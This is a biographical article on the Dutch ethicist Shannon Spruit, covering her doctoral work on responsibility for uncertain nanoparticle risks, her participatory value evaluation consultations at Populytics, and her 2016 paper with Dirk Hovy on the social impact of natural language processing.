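# Shannon Spruit: career and work on the ethics of technology and language technology

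## Education and career, from biomedical science to Populytics

Shannon Spruit is a Dutch ethicist of technology and a co-founder of Populytics, a company that consults large numbers of citizens on behalf of governments. She trained in biomedical science and medical anthropology, then took a doctorate in the philosophy of technology at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft), where she also did postdoctoral research on conflicts over energy. In 2016 she and Dirk Hovy, a researcher in language technology, published a paper on the social impact of computer systems that handle human language. She later co-authored work on the safety of chatbots led by Facebook AI Research (now Meta's FAIR). Her background is part of what makes her work interesting to people who study harms from language technology. Her doctoral research on nanoparticles dealt with who should do what when nobody can yet say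 how likely a harm is, and developers of language systems often face a similar difficulty.

The ethics of technology is the branch of applied philosophy that studies how people should design, use and govern technologies. One of its questions is whether an employer may expose workers to a new material before toxicologists know what it does to the lungs. Natural language processing (NLP) is the field concerned with building computer systems, such as translation programs and chatbots, that analyse or produce human language.

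Responsible research and innovation (RRI) is the view that researchers and innovators should consider society's needs and possible harms while they are still developing a technology. The European Union wrote it into Horizon 2020, its research funding programme. RRI's advocates interpret it in different ways. Spruit (2017) explains in *Managing the uncertain risks of nanoparticles* that René von Schomberg wants innovators to work on large problems such as global warming and food security. Jeroen van den Hoven proposes value-sensitive design, which identifies the values at stake for the people affected and builds them into a product from the start. Richard Owen and colleagues instead require the process to be attentive, inclusive, responsive and deliberative.

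### From biomedical science to energy conflicts

Spruit earned a BSc in biomedical sciences at the University of Amsterdam. In an interview with 4TU.Ethics (2023), the joint ethics centre of the four Dutch technical universities, she recalled that ethical issues were not discussed in class apart from one compulsory ethics course. She began teaching bioethics while still a student, and helped to develop courses for biologists, biomedical scientists and psychobiologists. A philosophy degree would have meant starting a second bachelor's, so she took an MSc in medical anthropology and sociology, also in Amsterdam.

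She then joined the Centre for Society & the Life Sciences at Radboud University Nijmegen, where she studied how nutrition scientists collaborate. She wrote a 2012 report with Daan Schuurbiers and Bart Penders on how to embed nutrigenomics (the study of how diet and genes interact) in the rest of nutrition science. She found she liked research best in an applied setting, and her manager pointed her to a doctoral position at TU Delft.

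Ibo van de Poel and Neelke Doorn supervised Spruit's doctorate, and she defended her thesis on 27 January 2017. In it she argues that responsibility for uncertain risks depends on the relationships between the people who make, handle and use a technology. Philosophy was new to her, and she told 4TU.Ethics that its graduate school courses helped her find her place in the field. One drawback she remembered was that the Dutch ethics of technology community is so settled that its conferences could feel like a work meeting with the same people.

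By the time her thesis went to print, Spruit was a postdoctoral researcher in TU Delft's department of Multi Actor Systems. Her project there, RESPONSE, was about how relations between stakeholders help give rise to controversies over energy technologies, and how formal and informal assessments interact. In 4TU.Ethics' *Shannon Spruit*, an undated first-person profile, she names Eefje Cuppen, Udo Pesch, Aad Correljé and Behnam Taebi as her colleagues and describes a mixture of anthropological and philosophical methods. With this post, she moved from the ethics of technology into the study of governance.

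### Teaching ethics to engineers

During her doctorate, Spruit taught engineering students and came to think that their ethics courses left out much of what stops engineers from acting well. Global Perspectives, a five-day summer programme for graduate engineers from the University of California, Berkeley, and graduate philosophers from Delft, prompted this view. Sunderland and colleagues (2014) report in *Teaching global perspectives* that students usually see ethics as a set of rules in professional codes. The organisers wanted participants to treat it as a source of research questions and invited them to write commentaries on the week.

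Spruit's commentary appeared in the *Journal of Responsible Innovation* in 2014, and she reworked it as the epilogue to her thesis. The commentary describes what happened after the participants went home. Many lost their enthusiasm after failing to share their ideas with engineering colleagues. Others felt sure of the right thing to do, but their funding arrangements left no room for it. One participant described a nano-ink for etching that was useful in research because it was well defined and easy to handle, but was too toxic to be desirable in consumer products. Sustainability arguments did not convince the funders that the project should use another ink.

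Spruit argues that engineering ethics textbooks offer little help with this. They train students to reason their way to the right action. When they consider the engineer's organisation, they mostly give guidelines on when whistleblowing is permissible, but whistleblowing is so risky, personally and commercially, that it should be a last resort. She wants students to learn how organisations change so that they can address a problem before it becomes part of the culture, and she suggests including research on the ethics of students' own organisations in the course.

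The evidence for this is a few recollections from one pilot week, which Spruit presents as personal experience. It is consistent with a longitudinal study that Sunderland and colleagues cite, in which engineering students' concern for public welfare declined during their education. But that decline could have other causes, and the study followed undergraduates, who do not yet have to satisfy funders and tenure committees.

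In 2015 Spruit tried another change to the curriculum, this time with Zoë Robaey, a fellow doctoral candidate. In *Ethical reflection through art, experience and interaction*, Spruit, Robaey and Spoelstra (2015) write that philosophers work mainly through written argument, which is not always the easiest medium for students from technical backgrounds. In their project, Impact!, students met artists and philosophers and then made a visual work about an ethical question in their future profession or the role of technology in society. Annick Spoelstra, a visual communication coach, helped them develop the works. Spruit and her co-authors count 13 students, while TU Delft announced 23 for the closing event, where a jury judged the projects and Van de Poel led a debate. The university library exhibited student work between 14 October and 16 December 2015, and TU Delft's *Exhibition Impact!* names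 eleven exhibitors.

### Populytics and participatory value evaluation

Spruit's work on energy conflicts brought her into contact with Niek Mouter, a Delft economist. Dutch authorities often respond to such conflicts by hiring consultants to do a cost-benefit analysis. Mouter had written his doctorate on that technique and had developed an alternative called participatory value evaluation (PVE), a consultation method in which citizens choose between policy options as if they were the decision-maker and explain their choices. Spruit and Mouter set up Populytics in 2020 to apply PVE commercially (Kieckens, 2022, *Analysis method TU Delft spin-off gives silent majority a voice*).

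In June of that year, Spruit and Mouter published *1376 inwoners van Súdwest-Fryslân over het toekomstige energiebeleid van hun gemeente* (2020), a report on a TU Delft consultation for a municipality in Friesland. Residents divided 100 points among six directions for local energy policy. Their favourite was for the municipality to take the lead, and 58% gave no points to becoming an energy supplier for the rest of the country. TU Delft cautioned that the second favourite, in which residents generate their own energy, may be less popular in the population at large, because randomly sampled participants gave it fewer points than those who had joined of their own accord.

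The later consultations are more elaborate. One of them took place in the Dutch region of Flevoland in June and July 2022. *Who is listening?* (de Vries, Mouter and colleagues, 2026), which Spruit co-authored, describes its design and compares seven energy consultations. Flevoland wanted at least 55% sustainable energy by 2030, had not yet decided how ambitious to be for 2050, and had little land to spare. Spruit, Mouter and Martijn de Vries, all of Populytics, held design workshops with the people involved, and policymakers and experts helped settle the options and the effects of each.

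A participant then opened a web page with a slider for every option, such as solar panels on roofs or wind turbines on land. Each slider had five positions, from not implementing the option to implementing it as far as possible. Dials showed the effects as the sliders moved. A red dial stopped the participant from continuing until they changed their package of options. An orange one brought up information about the consequences but let them continue, and a green one let them continue at once. Participants also explained their choices in writing. The researchers averaged the packages across a representative sample and read a random selection of the explanations, a few hundred in each consultation, to identify the values behind them.

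In Flevoland, 2,397 people took part. On average they committed most strongly to solar panels on roofs, then to insulation and energy storage, and least to solar and wind installations on land. When officials from the province and six municipalities discussed the results, they noticed that they had focused on how and where to produce more energy, while residents expected help with saving and storing it. The official in charge of revising the regional energy strategy used the results to describe how each recommendation related to citizens' values and concerns, which is a weaker influence than shaping the policy itself.

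Kieckens describes a consultation that may have had more influence on policy. Populytics and TU Delft consulted 36,000 people for the Dutch public health institute about measures against the coronavirus. Participants found a curfew more acceptable than closing schools, partly because they preferred measures that affect everyone in roughly the same way. When the virus returned in autumn 2021, the government chose an evening lockdown and cited the consultation among its reasons.

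In a cost-benefit analysis of the Flevoland question, analysts would estimate the effects of each package, convert them into money as far as they could, and compare the totals. In a PVE, citizens weigh the options within the limits the government faces, and their reasons form part of the result. Spruit had already criticized cost-benefit analysis in the thesis for relying heavily on probabilities, which nobody has for uncertain risks. PVE does not wholly avoid that problem, since someone still has to put numbers on the effects of each option.

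Its advocates also compare it with public meetings. Mouter, Shortall and colleagues, including Spruit, argue in *Including young people, cutting time and producing useful outcomes* (2021) that because meetings demand so much of people, those with an immediate interest in the issue are over-represented. More young people took part in Súdwest-Fryslân than usually come to a neighbourhood evening, but they were still under-represented, and in Flevoland the organisers added focus groups for the same reason.

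Some participants have objected that the method steers them. The complaint was most common in Wijk bij Duurstede, a municipality where 2,045 people took part in February 2024. A typical remark was "It is all very biased", and others felt the consultation was pushing them to accept wind turbines. Several councillors also criticised the fairness of the process and the accuracy of the analysis.

De Vries and colleagues answer that the local consultations took much of the blame for decisions made by higher levels of government. National government had set the target of 100% sustainable energy by 2050, and the municipality built it into the consultation, so residents who opposed the target had no way to refuse it. An official said that several councillors had found it hard to see that their own view was less common than they expected. Participants did grade the local consultations lower, at 6.6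 to 7.0 against 7.2 to 7.4 for the national ones. This fits the paper's explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that people are harder to please when the turbines may stand near their own homes. Mouter and Spruit declare in the paper that they own stock in Populytics, so they have a financial interest in the method they are defending. Their defence also concedes that a consultation that starts from the government's constraints has little to offer citizens who object to those constraints.

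### An "academic nomad"

Spruit was still at Populytics when that paper appeared online in December 2025, and her profile lists her as a researcher there. The company had 14 employees in January 2022 and 17 by the time of the 2023 interview. It has kept its ties to the university. Van den Berg (2023) lists Spruit as a coach in *Engaging Dutch citizens in the decision making of district heating networks*, a Delft master's thesis that compares PVE with a survey.

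In the interview with 4TU.Ethics, she called herself an "academic nomad" because she cares about research and putting it into practice but does not identify with a single discipline. She felt that she had the most intellectual freedom outside academia. Many of her staff have a background in philosophy, which she thinks is valuable for interpreting results, since presenting data and statistics is the easy part. She is fascinated that people's written answers often express the same value even when their choices differ.

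Kieckens describes such a case in a municipality that planned to install wind turbines. One large group supported the turbines because they thought the municipality should do its part against climate change, while another opposed them as a danger to public health. The Populytics team found that both groups wanted the municipality to take responsibility. That shared value is too general to settle whether the council should build the turbines, but it may give the two groups a starting point for discussion.

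She advises philosophers who want to have a social impact to unpack concepts that philosophers treat as obvious, without piling on terminology, and to speak up before they have solved a problem perfectly. She is firmest about how they should approach people in other fields. She said that academics tend to think they know better, when there are usually many reasons why things are not perfect, and that people find it strange when an outsider tells them what to do. She would have philosophers ask people what they do and think, and then think together with them.

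## Research at Delft on who is responsible for uncertain risks

Spruit had already worked with people from another field during her doctorate, when she and two engineers asked what nanotechnology researchers should do about harms that none of them can foresee or prevent alone. This work became one of the four studies in her 2017 thesis on nanoparticles, which have at least one dimension on the scale of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre).

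Nanoparticles have a large surface for their volume, which can make them highly reactive, and they pass easily through other materials and living tissue. Manufacturers put nano titanium dioxide in transparent sunscreen and use nanosilver to kill bacteria. Toxicologists worry about the same properties that make the particles useful. Some particles may cause lung disease, but for most there are too few data to set exposure limits. Spruit mentions the insecticide DDT, which was widely used in the 1950s and 1960s and is now illegal because it damages the environment.

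Engineers usually measure a risk by multiplying the likelihood of a harm by its severity. With an uncertain risk, they know which harms are possible but not how likely they are, so they cannot do this calculation. If the chance that a particle causes lung disease is somewhere between one in a million and one in a hundred, the highest estimate of the expected harm is ten thousand times the lowest. The product may therefore pass or fail a cost-benefit analysis depending on the estimate.

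Under the precautionary principle, not knowing enough about a risk is no excuse for failing to take precautions. On a strict reading, governments might have to ban many nanoproducts, including some that deliver drugs or filter water. It is also hard to know when the principle applies, because regulators need a reasonable concern before they act, and the uncertainty that makes precaution attractive also makes it hard to show that a concern is reasonable. A moderate reading allows people to use nanoparticles if they take precautions, but doesn't specify which precautions.

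### Why no one person seems responsible

Spruit's thesis is about forward-looking responsibility, which concerns what someone should do now to prevent a bad outcome, as opposed to backward-looking responsibility, which concerns praise, blame and accountability for what they have already done. For risks, forward-looking responsibility includes reducing, assessing and managing them, and telling others about them. Uncertainty changes these tasks. When laboratory tests cannot settle whether a particle is toxic, for instance, long-term monitoring matters more, and honest communication has to include how little anyone knows.

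It is hard to say who should do all this. A chemist may develop a particle in one country, a company may produce it in another, and a builder may spray it on a wall twenty years later. Each contributes only part of the eventual risk, and few could have foreseen all of it. Ethicists call this the problem of many hands, in which many people together cause a harm but none seems individually responsible for it.

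Holding everyone jointly responsible does not help much, because people differ in expertise, control and resources. Some authors argue instead that a social contract obliges science to give society something in return for public money. Spruit objects that this treats science and society as two unified groups, when scientists are themselves members of society and governments fund disciplines unevenly.

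Her alternative starts from the philosopher Larry May's idea that a person's responsibilities depend partly on their relationships. For example, a lecturer with a sick child may stay at home, even though more people would benefit from the lecture. Spruit starts with existing relationships and asks how relationships and responsibilities can fit each other when the risks are uncertain.

### Consent and precaution at work and in the shop

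One proposal for dealing with nanoparticles was to let people decide for themselves whether to accept the risk, as patients do before an operation. In *Informed Consent in Asymmetrical Relationships*, Spruit, van de Poel and Doorn (2016) examine whether informed consent can work outside medicine. They argue that people can give informed consent even to a risk that nobody understands, since medicines also turn out to have unexpected side effects and volunteers in drug trials accept even more uncertainty. Consent in such cases requires an open conversation about the limits of what anyone knows.

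Whether that conversation can take place depends on the relationship. They draw on research in bioethics, law and the social sciences to identify three factors that affect how much opportunity people have to reflect on a risk: how dependent they are on the party imposing it, how close the two are personally, and how far their interests align. Patients depend heavily on their doctors for information, but the two usually meet in person, and the doctor has a duty to act in the patient's interest and to mention alternative treatments.

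A shopper is more independent than a patient, but the producer never meets the shopper, cannot check whether they understood the label, and has no commercial reason to recommend a competitor's safer product. Employees see their employer often, and the law makes their safety a shared concern, but they depend on the employer, who controls their working conditions and their job. They may agree to a risk out of loyalty or because they cannot afford to lose the job.

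The three factors do not fully explain why consent works less well for employees than for patients, since Spruit and colleagues rate the two groups almost identically on all of them. The difference seems to lie in the kind of dependency. A patient mainly lacks the doctor's knowledge, which a good conversation can partly supply, but talking does not remove an employer's power over someone's livelihood. Employees may therefore gain more from a union than from more information. Labels have a similar limit, since they inform shoppers without bringing them closer to the producer.

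Employers have to protect their workers with or without consent, and this is where the moderate precautionary principle runs out. Dutch employers can choose among several guidelines that recommend different precautions for nanoparticles. Without exposure limits or shared standards, they have no scientific way to tell which is best. Spruit therefore turns to the ethics of care, a moral theory that grounds responsibilities in relationships of dependency, power and attention between people. When several precautions are on a par, she proposes, an employer should choose one that

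- expresses or creates a concern for the worker's safety that both sides share;
- comes out of regular direct contact between them, or leads to more of it;
- comes from an employer who responds to workers' needs, or makes the employer more responsive.

If no precaution meets all three conditions, responsiveness should decide which one to use. For example, if experts cannot rank two procedures for handling a powder, Spruit's criterion favours one that workers helped to write and review every month over one that an outside consultant designed.

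The weakness of the proposal is that two precautions may look equal only because nobody can measure the difference, so the procedure the workers helped to write could turn out to be the more dangerous one. Spruit accepts that her criterion does not remove the risk. She aims to create conditions in which imposing the remaining risk is acceptable, and she suggests that if harm still follows, it may be tragic without being irresponsible. A practical argument for the criterion is that an employer who listens to workers is more likely to hear early that something is wrong.

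### The duty to collectivize

Unlike employers and employees, nanotechnology researchers often have no relationship with one another, and *Just a Cog in the Machine?* (Spruit, Hoople and Rolfe, 2015) argues that they may have to create one. Gordon Hoople and David Rolfe were doctoral students in engineering at the University of California, Berkeley, when they met Spruit through the Global Perspectives programme. The three worked together from the summer of 2013 to the spring of 2015 and treated their collaboration as a form of research.

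At first, Spruit and the two engineers, Hoople and Rolfe, found each other's fields puzzling. Hoople and Rolfe thought much of the literature on the ethics of nanotechnology was speculative, and some of it was not about nanotechnology at all. Rolfe wanted to know about more immediate problems, such as exposure in the laboratory and the effects of particles on the environment. Spruit was surprised at how little opportunity daily research at Berkeley left for discussing these issues. The engineers contributed their knowledge of how Berkeley works. Spruit says in the thesis that the main philosophical idea and most of the text are hers.

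Their argument starts with how little an individual researcher can control. Nanotechnology is an enabling technology, meaning its effects come mostly from what people in other fields do with it. Physicists discovered the effect behind quantum dots (tiny crystals with unusual optical properties) in 1974, and the first commercial product to use them, a flat-panel television, appeared in 2013. It would be unreasonable to expect the discoverers to have steered that process. Companies often license the results of university research, which further reduces the researcher's control over them.

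The next candidate for responsibility is the field as a whole. A group can act as a collective agent if it has a way of making decisions, common aims, and members with assigned roles. Berkeley had more than 100 faculty members working on nanotechnology across ten departments, but no department of nanotechnology. There was an umbrella organisation, but participation was largely voluntary. Stephen Leone and Paul Alivisatos, two professors who both studied quantum dots, held appointments in four departments between them and had written one paper together. The authors consider such informal contact typical and conclude that the field is not organised enough to be responsible for anything.

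That leaves a gap, since individuals cannot develop the technology responsibly by themselves and there is no group to do it for them. To close it, the authors use an example from the philosopher Virginia Held. Strangers on a beach see someone drowning, and no one can manage the rescue alone. They are not an organised group, but we would still blame them if they failed to become one. Stephanie Collins, another philosopher, turned this intuition into a set of formal conditions, which Spruit and colleagues adapted to nanotechnology. Researchers have a duty to collectivize, that is, to help form a group able to deal with the problem, if:

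1. responsible research and innovation (RRI) in nanotechnology is morally pressing;
2. no researcher or group, such as a professional organisation or an authority, has the duty of RRI or takes independent steps that would lead to it, or too many of those with such duties neglect them;
3. a collective of researchers able to do RRI would, once it existed, have a duty to do it;
4. researchers can take steps towards organising themselves without considerable personal and moral costs;
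5. there is no reason to believe that other people will form a group with a stronger duty to do RRI.

To support the claim that RRI is morally pressing, the authors can point to the National Nanotechnology Initiative, an American federal programme that had received $19.4 billion since 2000 and has responsible development as one of its four goals. The authors also consider it democratic to let a range of values shape research, and expect this to produce better technologies.

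They use the Berkeley case as evidence that nobody already has the duty. This evidence is open to question, because a federal programme with responsible development among its goals has arguably accepted part of the duty. Other governments have assigned it directly to researchers. According to *The imagined scientist of science governance*, a study of Norwegian policy documents, Norway's nanotechnology strategy holds scientists and research organisations accountable for the social, environmental and health effects of their work. Spruit and her co-authors could reply that a government cannot create a duty by demanding what no individual can do. They could also say that those with the duty are neglecting it, which would also satisfy the condition.

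Collins does not explain why a new collective would acquire a duty as soon as it exists. The authors derive the duty from the group's abilities. If organised researchers could bring about responsible development, they should. This condition therefore depends on whether such a group would be effective, a question the authors return to.

On the burden of organising, they argue that researchers at every level can do something, depending on their position and power. Scientists know how to set up procedures and divide tasks, and in the early years of computing software engineers organised themselves and wrote codes of practice. That precedent shows that a new field can organise itself, but it gives little indication of the burden on a doctoral student who tries to do so in someone else's laboratory.

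The last condition may be the hardest to meet. The authors assume that a group with more capacity to act has a stronger duty, and they say that the companies that license inventions often have more influence over the products than the inventors do. An alliance of those companies might therefore have the stronger duty. The authors offer no evidence on whether such an alliance is likely to form.

If all five conditions hold, researchers must take steps towards forming a collective, the collective must then do RRI, and each member must carry out the role it assigns them. Those who take no adequate steps run what the authors call an irresponsible moral risk. (The journal version of that sentence lacks a "not" and so condemns the people who do act; Spruit corrected it in the thesis.)

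### Objections to the duty

The authors do not claim to have shown that Berkeley's researchers meet every condition, and they raise three difficulties. One is that an uncertain risk may never materialise, so the need to act is less obvious than when someone is drowning. They suggest using the precautionary principle to establish urgency, since it holds that researchers with reason to expect harm should not wait for proof. This is consistent with Spruit's view that the principle gives too little guidance, because it can show that some precaution is necessary without showing which. But the principle works better for toxic particles than for nanotechnology as a whole, which also includes ever smaller transistors.

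It is also unclear who has to organise. Some researchers use the word "nanotechnology" to attract funding without feeling part of a nanotechnology community, while others avoid the word. One Berkeley speaker worked at the nanoscale but thought "nanoengineer" was a useless category. Spruit and her co-authors reply that the duty depends on a shared problem and does not require a shared identity. It falls on those able to help establish an effective group.

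The remaining difficulty is knowing in advance whether the group would be effective. In response, the paper proposes adding a test of fairness, under which those who have received money because of the nanotechnology label have a duty to organise. This is a sensible way to decide who should bear the burden, but it does not establish whether the group would be effective, since well-funded researchers could still fail to influence what companies make forty years later.

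Later work on a similar idea adds to these doubts. In *The Collective Responsibilities of Science*, Politi (2024) criticises a proposal by the philosophers Fleisher and Šešelja that scientists have a duty to join forces against threats to knowledge, such as abandoning a good hypothesis too early. In a large community, each scientist may reasonably think that their own contribution makes no difference, so the group never forms. It is also unclear whether the person to start should be a postdoc who has to finish an article by the end of the month or a world-famous professor. Politi argues that junior researchers with little knowledge or power should be exempt.

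Much of this applies to the duty to collectivize. The condition about costs is a partial reply, because it excuses people for whom organising would be too great a burden, and the authors expect more of those with more power. But everyone may still wait for someone else to organise.

Politi's own solution draws on a later book by Collins, in which one knowledgeable person on the beach gives the other bathers their tasks. A research team can likewise give some members special responsibility for its effects on society, while the rest have a duty to check that those members do the work. This suits a team with a leader. In a field spread over ten departments, someone would first have to get the other researchers to accept a leader, which is the problem the Berkeley paper began with.

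### Caring relationships and polluted land

In the remaining study, Spruit uses the ethics of care to describe what kind of relationships researchers should build. Writers in this tradition often discuss pairs, such as a parent and a child, but innovation involves networks. She therefore distinguishes five roles: the person who receives care, the person who gives it, those who provide resources, those who claim resources on the receiver's behalf, and those who support the care-giver.

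Her example is nanoremediation, in which contractors inject nanoparticles into the ground to clean up polluted soil and water. The method is attractive because it can reach pollution under buildings without excavation. NanoRem, a European project with 28 partners in 13 countries, was trying to bring it to market. The workers who handle the particles are among those at risk, since iron nanoparticles can catch fire easily and the effects of exposure are uncertain. In this network, the employer gives care to the worker, governments and unions make claims on the worker's behalf, and safety specialists assist the employer.

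Spruit then describes individual relationships by six features. For a remediation worker and their employer, they look like this:

| Feature | What makes a relationship caring | Employer and remediation worker |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency | Someone looks after those who cannot meet their own needs | The worker relies on the employer for protective equipment and safe storage |
| Power | The stronger party does not exploit the weaker | The employer controls the worker's income and has more say over how they work |
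| Attention | The care-giver gets to know this particular person's needs | The law can require monitoring, but can hardly enforce attention to each individual |
| Responsiveness | The person receiving care can react to it | The worker reports conditions that make safe work impossible |
| Emotional engagement | Each side minds what happens to the other | A shared commitment to safety affects whether workers can change an unsafe practice |
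| Availability | Help is there when someone needs it | Regulators and safety specialists support the employer |

Dependency and power set limits on caring relationships. A relationship can be caring without either, but it stops being caring when they leave one person vulnerable or exploited. The other four features are minimum requirements for care. Attention and responsiveness improve the care itself, and emotional engagement and availability make the relationship last.

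The framework fits this pair better than others. Spruit also applied it to the European Union as a funder and the researchers it paid, and could not say what emotional engagement would mean between them. She suggests that a commitment to a shared goal might be a better test for such relationships. Another problem is that a hospital exists to care for people, whereas NanoRem existed to develop a technology, with care as a constraint on how to do it. The evidence is also thin, since it comes from the project's website and from observations at a 2015 conference, where a workshop meant to find out what users needed drew about six people from outside the project, not counting Spruit. She presents the case as a proof of concept and did not study how the people involved experienced their relationships.

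### The right kind of relationships

The four studies leave Spruit with a dilemma. She can fit responsibilities to existing relationships, as she does when she adapts informed consent to the workplace, but some responsibilities are too urgent to be limited in this way. Alternatively, people can build relationships for the sake of responsibility, as the duty to collectivize requires, but this treats relationships as mere tools when they also have value in themselves.

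Spruit's solution is to treat good relationships as part of responsibility, because taking responsibility for another person builds or maintains a caring relationship with them. An employer who stays in contact with workers, listens to them and is there when something goes wrong is already exercising responsibility for a risk that nobody can yet calculate. This helps under uncertainty because people can judge the relationships between a technology's developers and users even when they cannot judge whether the technology is desirable.

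Trust is a sign that relationships and responsibilities fit together. Spruit borrows the philosopher Annette Baier's account, in which one person trusts another with something they value. A worker who trusts a colleague with dangerous materials does not need to list in advance every accident the colleague should prevent. Spruit adds that trust should not be blind, because the colleague may still let the worker down. She leaves to further empirical research the question of whether people who build such relationships actually take more responsibility for uncertain risks.

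## Dirk Hovy and the ethics of natural language processing, 2016–2017

Spruit's work on language technology grew out of a research stay in Denmark during her doctorate. In her thesis acknowledgements, she thanks the people she met there and reminds one of them, Dirk, that their "coffee table conversations" have since become an academic workshop. Dirk Hovy was working at the University of Copenhagen's Center for Language Technology at the time, and the workshop took place in Valencia in April 2017.

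Hovy and Spruit had already written a paper together, and the Dutch research grant behind Spruit's thesis also funded her part in it. *The Social Impact of Natural Language Processing* (Hovy and Spruit, 2016) brings terms from the ethics of technology into a field that had hardly discussed ethics. Most of the ethical debate about data concerned privacy, which they saw as a problem for everyone who handles data. They wanted to look at social justice, meaning whether individuals and groups have equal opportunities to use resources, make themselves heard and be represented in society. The short position paper relies on earlier studies, several of them Hovy's.

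### How language research escaped ethics review

Medical researchers need approval from a review board before they experiment on people. The rules go back to the Nuremberg trials, which exposed the experiments of Nazi doctors. NLP researchers rarely needed approval because they mostly studied newspaper articles and novels. These texts were already public, often old, and only loosely connected with a particular author, so a program that labelled their verbs was unlikely to harm anyone.

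Social media posts are different because their writers are living people whom the results can affect. Posts also reveal information their writers never meant to give. Word choice reflects a person's age, gender and background, and by 2016 researchers had built programs to predict these and other characteristics, including income and personality. A board that asks only whether researchers are experimenting on people would miss this, since researchers can profile people without contacting them.

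Hovy and Spruit searched the ACL Anthology, the online archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics, for words beginning with "ethic" and got three results: a panel discussion, a book review, and a paper mostly about legal and quality issues in datasets. Repeating the search would be a poor way to measure change because, as Hutchinson (2024) warns in *Modeling the Sacred*, the Anthology's search engine does not return stable counts. The original count of three may have been unstable too.

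Ethics statements, the sections in which authors discuss the ethics of their own work, became more common between 2022 and 2023. The dataset in *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP* (2024) contains 480 of them from 3,357 papers in the 2022 Anthology and 1,100 from 4,691 papers in the 2023 one, a rise from about 14% to 23%.

### Exclusion

The paper sorts harms by the stage of research at which they arise. Exclusion starts with the data, because every collection of text comes from particular people. Standard models are built on the assumption that new text will resemble their training data, and they make more mistakes when it doesn't. Psychologists had a similar problem when they drew conclusions about human nature from participants who were mostly Western, educated and rich.

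Hovy and Spruit cite studies of programs that label each word as a noun, verb or other part of speech. Undated slides by Hovy, *Five Sources of Biases in NLP (and What to Do about Them)*, give some of the figures. On 600 user reviews, accuracy was about one to two percentage points lower for writers under 35 than for those over 45. Text with features of African-American Vernacular English scored 72.7 out of 100, compared with 78.6 for text without them.

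The age gap is small, but it appears in one of the simplest tasks in the field, and other programs may use the mislabelled words as input. Hovy and Spruit worry that such gaps will carry over into products. They suggest that language technology may be easier to use for white men from California than for women or people of Latino or Arab descent, though they give no measurements.

One remedy is to remove some of the text from the over-represented group. If a dataset had 9,000 sentences by older writers and 1,000 by younger ones, a researcher could keep 1,000 of each. This balances the groups but discards 80% of the data, so the model may get worse for older writers without getting much better for younger ones. Researchers can also use existing population statistics to correct the model during training.

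### Overgeneralization and the option of no answer

Overgeneralization comes from the model. A program that predicts people's age or gender usually has to assign one of the categories, even when the evidence is weak. Hovy and Spruit give the example of an email congratulating someone on their retirement on their 30th birthday. That mistake would only puzzle the recipient, but the same method can predict religion or sexual orientation given the right training data, and few people would accept the same error rate for those predictions.

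Hovy and Spruit propose that developers ask "would a false answer be worse than no answer?" As an invented example, suppose a model makes a guess about each of 1,000 people and its confidence is accurate, so that guesses made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A right answer scores one point and no answer scores zero. A wrong answer loses one point when the model is choosing a birthday greeting, and nine when it is guessing someone's religion.

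| Confidence | People | Right | Wrong | Points, greeting | Points, religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 380 | 20 | +360 | +200 |
| 80% | 300 | 240 | 60 | +180 | −300 |
| 60% | 300 | 180 | 120 | +60 | −900 |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | +600 | −1,000 |

For greetings, the program should answer every time. For religion, it should answer only for the 400 people about whom it is 95% sure, which turns a loss of 1,000 points into a gain of 200. In general, if a wrong answer loses *c* points, answering gains points on average only when the confidence is above *c*/(1 + *c*), which is 50% for the greeting and 90% for religion.

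The threshold calculation fails when a model is overconfident, as models often are. A model may also be less sure about people who are rare in its training data, so it would more often leave them without an answer, which brings back the problem of exclusion.

Besides confidence thresholds, the paper recommends a dummy category for cases that fit none of the labels, heavier penalties for serious errors during training, and regularization, which discourages a model from relying on accidental patterns in the data.

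Hovy and Spruit mention bias confirmation as another result of relying on wrong answers, but do not define it. Hovy and Prabhumoye (2021) give an example that fits in a later article, *Five sources of bias in natural language processing*. They describe a system that translates a Turkish sentence with gender-neutral pronouns as "He is a doctor, she is a nurse". Readers who already expect doctors to be men will find nothing odd in the translation.

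### Overexposure and underexposure

Some harms come from the choice of research topic. Hovy and Spruit borrow the availability heuristic from psychology, in which people judge something as more important because it comes to mind easily. For instance, people think cities they have heard of are larger than cities they haven't. If study after study found that one group's language was hard to process, readers might come to see the group as difficult or abnormal. They present this as a possibility and cite no case of NLP research having that effect.

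Underexposure is easier to document. Hovy and Spruit report that 11 of the 31 most frequent languages in a random sample of tweets from 2013 had no treebank, a collection of grammatically annotated texts that researchers use to build and test language tools. They suspect that the focus on English also shaped the field's methods. N-gram models, which predict a word from the few words before it, suit English because English words have few forms. Finnish words have many forms, which makes any given sequence of words rarer, so researchers who had started from Finnish might have chosen another approach.

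The figure of 11 is probably a mistake. Hovy and Prabhumoye write that about two-thirds of the 31 languages lacked a treebank, and Hovy's slides put the share at 65%. Eleven is 35% of 31, so the 2016 paper seems to have swapped the numbers of languages with and without one. The shortage was therefore worse than the paper suggested, but it has since improved. Hovy and Prabhumoye credit the Universal Dependencies project, which annotates many languages using a common scheme, with addressing it, but add that most conferences still concentrate on languages with plenty of data.

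Neither exposure problem has a technical fix. Hovy and Spruit suggest checking whether a project reinforces an existing bias, but admit that this may only become clear in hindsight. English has the largest market and the most ready-made tools, so it is the easiest language for trying a new idea, and researchers keep using it even when they know about the problem.

### Dual use

A technique can do harm even if its developers avoid all these problems. Dual use is the possibility that a technique built for a good purpose also serves a harmful one, and the paper gives several examples:

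- Analysis of writing style can settle who wrote a historical text, and can also identify an anonymous political dissident.
- Programs that decode slang and hidden messages can help a censor, while related methods can uncover censorship.
- The techniques that detect fake reviews can also generate them.

Hovy and Spruit do not think individual researchers can solve this, and call for a concerted effort by the whole community. That resembles the duty to collectivize, which Spruit had worked out with two engineers the year before. Hovy and Spruit do not refer to that work or specify what the community should do. They note that a series of workshops funded by DARPA, the American defence research agency, helped to form the field in the 1990s, while some scholars refuse military funding on moral grounds. They leave each researcher to decide whether to accept it.

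### The public debate about AI

Hovy and Spruit also wanted practitioners to lead ethical discussions, which they thought would make the discussions more constructive. They thought people outside the field either dismissed AI altogether or exaggerated its dangers, and they cited press articles from 2012 and 2015 about AI escaping human control. They called the public discussion of these dangers "frantic" and attributed it partly to overexposure.

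Practitioners know what their systems can do, but they also have careers and funding at stake, and the paper does not explain how people harmed by a system would get a say. Nor does it examine the arguments in the articles it cites. Frequent discussion of a danger may lead people to overestimate it, but this possibility doesn't show how large the danger is. Hovy and Prabhumoye later wrote that worries about AI's power had been mostly theoretical while datasets and computers were small, and that "the age of academic innocence is over".

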